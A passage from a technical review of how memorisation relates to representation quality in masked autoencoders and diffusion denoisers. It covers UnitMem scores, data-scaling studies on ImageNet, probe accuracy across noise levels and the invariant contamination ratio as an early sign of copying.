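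In a small masked autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10, the score rose with depth. Measured after the fully connected layers, it was 0.039 in the second of 12 blocks, 0.129 in the sixth and 0.303 in the last. Differences carry over from earlier layers, so the increase within a layer is more informative than the score itself. In the last block, the fully connected part added 0.022 and the attention part 0.010. On ImageNet, a masked autoencoder and a DINO encoder with similar probe accuracy had almost the same pattern.

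A second measure, UnitMem, scores how selectively an individual unit responds to one training image. The score is (a − b)/(a + b), where a is the unit's average response to different views of the image that activates it most, and b is its average response to all the other images. A unit with a = 3 and b = 1 scores 0.5, and one that responds to only one image scores 1. Such a unit resembles those in the spiky codes of two-layer denoising autoencoders, where one unit can store one sample.

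However, UnitMem has no comparison encoder, so a unit that detects stripes would score highly if the training set contained one zebra, even if it responded just as strongly to zebras outside the training set. Wang and colleagues checked the measure by fine-tuning single units on one image, and the scores rose as expected. This shows that UnitMem detects memorisation when it is present, but a high score could still have another cause.

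They also switched off 10% of the units in a small convolutional encoder, which was not a masked autoencoder. Probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.4% to 49.2% when they removed the units with the highest UnitMem scores, to 56.8% when they removed random units, and to 62.6% when they removed the lowest-scoring ones. They take this as evidence that memorisation is necessary for transfer. But a unit that responds equally to every image has a UnitMem of 0 and carries no information about any of them, so removing such units should lower accuracy only slightly even in an encoder that has memorised nothing.

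### Pretraining on a few thousand images

El-Nouby, Izacard and colleagues (2021), in *Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?*, studied how many images masked pretraining needs. They tested BEiT, which predicts a category for each hidden patch instead of its pixels, and their own variant, SplitMask. SplitMask predicts each half of an image from the other and trains the two halves to have similar codes. Every encoder received the same number of weight updates, so images in smaller datasets were repeated more often, up to 30,000 times each. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning on iNaturalist 2019, a set of 265,240 labelled photographs of species.

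| Pretraining method | 1% of ImageNet (about 12,800 images) | 10% | All 1.28 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | 74.1% | 74.5% | 75.2% |
| SplitMask | 74.8% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| DINO | 70.1% | 73.1% | 78.4% |
| With labels | 71.6% | 75.0% | 75.8% |

The masked methods lost at most 1.1 points of accuracy when pretrained on a hundredth of the data, while DINO lost 8.3. SplitMask reached its best accuracy with 5% of ImageNet, and pretraining it on only 1,000 images improved accuracy by about 4 points over no pretraining. DINO was still the best method when pretrained on all the images.

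Pretraining on the target task's own images also worked well. After pretraining on 20,210 photographs of scenes, BEiT labelled pixels as accurately as it did after pretraining on ImageNet, with an overlap score of 45.6 in both cases. A small encoder pretrained on 8,144 photographs of cars reached 92.7% accuracy, compared with 92.4% after ImageNet pretraining and 35.3% without pretraining. A larger encoder did better with ImageNet pretraining, reaching 93.9% compared with 92.7% after pretraining on the car photographs.

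The models showed signs of overfitting on the smallest sets. Performance on cars worsened after very long training, and El-Nouby and colleagues needed stronger image distortions and more masking to avoid early overfitting. All these accuracies were measured after fine-tuning on thousands of labelled images, so they show that a small pretraining set gives a good starting point, which is a weaker result than showing that the frozen code is good.

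### Larger models and longer training

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On Data Scaling in Masked Image Modeling*, reached a less optimistic conclusion after training larger networks for longer. They hid 60% of each image and trained for up to 500,000 steps, with 2,048 images per step. A run of that length on 10% of ImageNet uses each image about 8,000 times. The table shows the best ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning.

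| Encoder weights | 128,000 images | 256,000 | 641,000 | 1.28 million | 14.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 million | 83.2% | 83.7% | 84.0% | 84.1% | – |
| 87 million | 83.6% | 84.6% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| 195 million | 83.7% | 84.7% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 85.8% |
| 655 million | – | 84.4% | 85.7% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| 1,061 million | – | – | 85.8% | 86.5% | 86.5% |

The smallest encoder gained 0.9 points from ten times as many images, while the one with 195 million weights gained 2.2. With 256,000 images, the 655-million-weight encoder did slightly worse than the 195-million-weight one. No encoder gained more than 0.1 points from training on more than 1.28 million images. Xie and colleagues conclude that masked training needs large datasets. Their results support this up to the size of ImageNet, and they suspect that a network with more than a billion weights would overfit at that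 size too.

Differences in training length help explain why the two studies disagree. For the 655-million-weight encoder, using all of ImageNet instead of half raised accuracy by less than 0.1 points after 125,000 steps, but by nearly 0.5 points after 500,000. El-Nouby and colleagues' ImageNet training processed about 384 million images, much closer to the shorter run (256 million) than to the longer one (about a billion).

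Overfitting also hurt transfer. When the 195-million-weight encoder trained on 128,000 images, its pixel-labelling score fell from 43.4 after 125,000 steps to 41.9 after 500,000. With all of ImageNet, the score rose from 48.0 to 51.1 over the same period. The training images stayed the same throughout each run, so rarity cannot explain the decline.

The overfitted encoder and its decoder also seemed to have memorised some training images. In one example, they restored a dog's black hair although the visible patches showed only white hair. A network trained on all of ImageNet, which included the same picture, filled in white. Xie and colleagues describe the first result as "remembering". They did not compute memorisation scores, but if scores rise with training here as they did on CIFAR-10, more memorisation goes with worse transfer in this case.

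### Loss as a guide to transfer

The loss on held-out images predicted transfer well. Across five tasks, its correlation with performance after fine-tuning was between −0.54 and −0.91, whether or not the models had overfitted. Training loss was a poor predictor, because lower training loss was associated with better performance among models that had not overfitted but worse performance among those that had.

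Xie and colleagues' result is consistent with Balestriero and LeCun's finding that reconstruction error gives little information about the code, because Xie and colleagues compared only models with the same objective and mostly the same simple decoder.

Validation loss was less closely related to fine-tuned accuracy when the decoder changed. Replacing a linear decoder with one of eight blocks lowered the training loss from 0.46 to 0.41 and raised the validation loss from 0.47 to 0.50, but fine-tuned accuracy rose only from 84.4% to 84.5%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger decoder protected the encoder from overfitting. If so, a masked autoencoder can memorise training data in its decoder, which engineers discard before fine-tuning.

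In one comparison, pretraining on images from fewer classes barely changed accuracy after fine-tuning. An encoder pretrained on about 128,000 images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes reached 83.5%, and one pretrained on a similar number from only 100 classes reached 83.4%. However, fine-tuning showed both encoders all 1,000 classes, which could have hidden a difference in the codes they learned during pretraining.

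### Fresh masks and recent results

More recent work supports the idea that the content of the pretraining data matters as well as its size. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) trains encoders to predict the codes of hidden patches instead of their pixels. A larger dataset improved pixel labelling but slightly lowered ImageNet accuracy. An encoder trained on photographs of places recognised scenes better than one trained on the 14-million-image version of ImageNet (77.5% against 74.5%), but did worse on ImageNet.

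Pretraining on the target data does not always beat ordinary supervised training. In *Do Masked Autoencoders Improve Downhole Prediction?* (2026), a frozen encoder pretrained on measurements from oil-well-style drilling performed worse than a network trained directly on labels. The study does not show how the result changes as the share of pretraining data used varies from 5% to 100%.

Medina Moreira and colleagues studied how changing the masks can get more from a small dataset. Each image can have one fixed mask, a fixed collection of masks, or a new mask every time it is used. Their theory predicts that more masks per image reduce the number of images needed to find the shared direction. In experiments without random crops and flips, new masks gave better accuracy than fixed ones for a convolutional autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes.

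Adding crops and flips to the transformer's training narrowed the gap, mainly by improving results with fixed masks. A new crop puts different content under the same mask, so it also creates a new prediction task. This may be why changing masks gave little benefit in earlier studies.

New masks cannot fully replace new views or new images. Even with over a million training images, the encoder trained by He and colleagues had a probe accuracy of 65.7% without cropping and 73.5% with it. Xie and colleagues used random crops and flips throughout, but their larger encoders still overfitted on 128,000 images. El-Nouby and colleagues' finding that small pretraining sets can be enough therefore still holds for moderately sized networks and moderate training lengths, especially when the images resemble those of the target task, but not for large networks trained for much longer.

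## Features of diffusion denoisers before and after memorisation begins

Xie and colleagues' masked autoencoders transferred worse once they had overfitted, but the study did not measure how much they had memorised. Transfer and memorisation are easier to track together during one training run with a diffusion denoiser, because the same network generates pictures that can be checked for copies and produces codes that a classifier can use.

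### Reading a code from a denoiser

A diffusion denoiser has many layers and uses the same weights at every noise level, so each combination of layer and noise level gives a different code. To test one combination, researchers add noise to labelled images and pass each image once through the frozen network. They then average the chosen layer's activations over all positions and train a linear probe on the averages. *Denoising Diffusion Autoencoders are Unified Self-supervised Learners* (2023) tests a grid of layers and noise levels this way and reports the best accuracy.

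*Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) points out that the noise level both sets how much noise the image contains and, as an input to the network, changes how the network processes the image. *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling* separates these effects by giving the network clean images along with a nonzero noise level. The best codes still came from an intermediate level, so noise in the image does not fully explain how accuracy varies with noise level.

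The same paper reports probe accuracies for large pretrained denoisers. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 93.7% at σ = 0.008, 95.2% at 0.06 and 56.2% at 1.92. On TinyImageNet, it was 32.2% at 0.008, 42.1% at 0.585 and 15.1% at 1.92. The rise before the peak was 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 9.9 on TinyImageNet.

The choice of layer can matter more than the noise level. Nieto Juscafresa, Mazcuñán Herreros and Sullivan (2026), in *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, trained a denoiser on images of 70 classes of plankton. Classification accuracy with features from the best layer stayed between 91.6% and 92.4% at the six lowest noise levels they tried. At the best of those levels, accuracy ranged from 41.4% to 92.4% across 12 layers.

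### Why accuracy can peak at an intermediate noise level

*Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling* explains the peak with a simple model of the data. Each class has its own r-dimensional subspace, orthogonal to the others. A sample has variance 1 along each direction of its own class's subspace and a smaller variance δ² along those of the other subspaces. The smaller-variance component represents details that do not help identify the class, such as the background of a photograph.

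If the best denoiser is certain of the class, it multiplies the class directions by 1/(1 + σ²) and the others by δ²/(δ² + σ²). For δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.3, these factors are 0.92 and 0.31, so denoising removes most of the distracting detail and little of the class signal. With two classes, the ratio of class signal to distracting detail in the output is then

(δ² + σ²) / (δ⁴(1 + σ²)),

which keeps growing with the noise level. But at high noise the denoiser can no longer tell which class the sample belongs to, and it mixes the two classes' directions. The table compares this formula with the ratio in a trained denoiser, for δ = 0.2.

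| Noise level σ | Ratio if the class were certain | Ratio in the trained denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 25 | 24.9 |
| 0.140 | 37 | 35.8 |
| 0.296 | 73 | 58.3 |
| 0.585 | 178 | 20.8 |
| 1.923 | 497 | 1.6 |

In a similar experiment with three classes, probe accuracy rose and fell along with this ratio.

The peak disappears if the classes are far apart to begin with. On artificial data of that kind, accuracy was 100% at the lowest noise levels and fell to 52.6% at σ = 1.49, so a curve that only falls does not prove memorisation.

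The theory predicts a peak for a denoiser that has learned the source of the data, but it does not cover one that has stored its training samples. A plausible reason such a denoiser would have no peak is that, at moderate noise, it pulls an unseen image towards training images that may belong to another class.

### Small training sets and long training

The low-rank model paper trained two sizes of U-Net on 256 to 32,768 CIFAR-10 images. It measured memorisation with a generalisation score, which compares 10,000 generated images with the training set and falls as the model copies more. As the training set shrank, the score fell and the peak in probe accuracy flattened. With the smallest sets, accuracy only declined as the noise level rose. The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't tabulate them.

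Every network processed 50 million images in total. A network trained on 256 images therefore saw each one about 195,000 times, while a network trained on 32,768 images saw each one about 1,500 times. This experiment therefore changed both the number of distinct images and how often each was repeated.

A second set of experiments tracked networks during training on fixed training sets: 4,096 images from CIFAR-10, 4,096 from CIFAR-100, 3,680 photographs of pets and 2,048 images from TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the curve of accuracy against noise level had a clear peak for roughly the first 7.5 million images processed, or 1,800 passes through the training set, and the peak accuracy rose. Later the peak flattened, the highest accuracy began to fall, and the generated pictures increasingly resembled training images.

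On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the best probe accuracy also rose and fell with image quality, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images in the feature space of another network, and a lower FID means better quality.

The researchers trained the probes in these runs on the same few thousand images as the denoiser, then tested them on new images. If the denoiser encodes memorised images differently from new ones, a probe trained on memorised images may fail on new ones even though the codes of the new images are still good. Training the probe on labelled images the denoiser has never seen would remove this problem.

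### Codes worsen before copies appear

To tell whether the codes worsen before copying starts, one has to count copies throughout the run. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles*, did this with a measure of code quality that needs no labels. They make two versions of each training image with random crops, flips, colour changes and noise, and split the codes into a part that the versions share and a part that differs between them. Along each direction in code space, they divide the variance of the shared part across images by the variance of the differing part. If the average of these ratios is a, the invariant contamination ratio (ICR) is

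1 / (1 + a).

The ICR is 0.5 when a = 1 and 0.2 when a = 4, so lower is better. In pretrained networks, it was lowest at the noise levels where probe accuracy was highest.

They tracked the ICR in three runs, on 4,096 CIFAR-10 images, 10,000 small ImageNet images and 20,000 larger ones. At regular intervals they also generated 10,000 images and counted an image as a copy if its cosine similarity to a training image exceeded 0.6 according to a separate copy-detection network. In all three runs the ICR fell and then rose, and the share of copies stayed near zero until after the ICR had passed its minimum. In the run on 10,000 ImageNet images, the minimum came after about 700 passes through the data.

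This is good evidence that the codes start to change before copies appear, but weaker evidence that they become less useful at that point, because the ICR is only a proxy for probe accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 run, a label-based score of how well the codes separate the classes also rose and then fell, though it levelled off early and poorly tracked the later growth in copying.

A network can store training images without generating them, so its codes may worsen before it generates its first copy but after memorisation has begun. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) tests this by training networks on sets of different sizes and checking whether the training images are still attractors. As the training set grows, the networks stop generating copies before the training images stop being attractors. Bonnaire and colleagues likewise found that test loss rises before copying starts. The rise in the ICR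 may therefore be an early effect of memorisation.

The generated pictures also change before memorisation is complete. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), a network trained on 10,000 faces overproduced common features at this stage, after its FID had reached its best value. It also copied typical faces earlier than unusual ones, whereas van den Burg and Williams found that variational autoencoders more often memorised unlikely faces.

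Validation loss is a less dependable warning sign of memorisation. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), validation loss on faces fell throughout training for every training set size, even in networks that memorised. The paper proposes monitoring the curvature of the loss around each training image instead, which increases as training continues.

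In the plankton study, the decline in feature quality could be detected from the validation loss but not from the FID. Nieto Juscafresa and colleagues compared the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, after 100 of 250 passes, with an overfitted one. The overfitted network had a better FID, but its probe accuracy was 88.1% instead of 92.4%. They did not count copies, so we can't tell whether the decline began before or after copying. The comparison does show that images can improve, as judged by the FID, while the codes get worse. One likely reason is that copies of a large and varied training set have nearly the same overall statistics as new images.

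A probe requires labels, which is a disadvantage in an early warning. The ICR requires neither labels nor generated images, and its trend can be estimated from a few hundred to a few thousand training images. But it was unstable when random cropping was the only alteration, and its minimum can be recognised only after training has passed it, so anyone using it to decide when to stop would have to save earlier versions of the network.

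### Memorisation or too little data

A small training set could independently cause poor codes, by giving the network little to learn from, and memorisation, by making the images easy to store. Comparing training sets of different sizes therefore cannot separate the effect of memorisation on the codes from the effect of scarce data, but following one network over time partly can. A network trained on 4,096 images had better codes early in training than later, although the data stayed the same. The shortage of data may limit how good the codes get, but it cannot by itself explain why they then get worse.

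Long training alone does not explain the decline either. When Li and colleagues trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the ICR kept falling. The total variance of the codes grew with both 50,000 and 4,096 images, but with 50,000 most of the growth was in the part shared by different versions of an image. With 4,096, that part stopped growing while the differences between versions kept increasing. The decline therefore seems to require long training on few images. Memorisation occurs under the same conditions, so this comparison does not show that storing individual images damages the code.

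Denoisers can also have poor codes for reasons unrelated to memorisation. In one experiment using the low-rank model's CIFAR-10 set-up, a denoiser trained only at σ = 0.002 had a probe accuracy of 32.3%. Copying the input is almost correct when there is so little noise, and the researchers attribute the poor codes of such denoisers to learning the identity map. Heavy dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised accuracy only to 38.1%, while training on three noise levels at once raised it to 58.6%.

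In *Elucidating Representation Degradation Problem in Diffusion Model Training*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe another cause of poor codes at high noise. Part of what the network has to predict is random, so its gradients fluctuate even when its predictions are as good as possible. Because all noise levels share the same weights, fluctuations from one level can disturb the codes at another. This can happen with any amount of data, so poor codes at high noise don't necessarily indicate memorisation.

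A stronger test would keep the training set and the number of steps fixed and vary how much the network memorises in some other way. The table lists the main options and what these studies have measured.

| What changes at fixed n | Effect on memorisation | Effect on codes |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Copies appear late in training | Probe accuracy and the ICR first improve, then worsen |
| Model size | Larger models start to memorise sooner | Probes on two sizes of U-Net, but no test that isolates memorisation |
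| Learning rate | Larger rates delay memorisation | Not measured |

The findings on model size and learning rate come from Marion and Wu, who did not train probes. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) also counts copies and measures FID at many points during training, but it does not test the codes. Adding probes to such runs would take fairly little compute, because the denoisers would not need retraining if the researchers had saved them.

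Comparisons between model sizes are the hardest of these to interpret, since a larger network can also learn better general features. Changing the learning rate has a similar problem, because larger rates improved the best picture quality as well as delaying memorisation. Stronger regularisation could also change the codes directly. An ideal experiment would use several of these methods to reduce memorisation by the same amount, then check whether they preserve the codes equally well.

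One could cause memorisation without a shortage of data by repeating a few hundred images many times within a large training set, then train a probe on other images. Zhang and colleagues found that memorised images have concentrated codes and new images have spread-out ones, even within the same model, so memorisation might damage only the codes of the repeated images. If the probe were as accurate on the other images as it is without the repeats, memorising some images would not be enough to spoil the codes of the rest.
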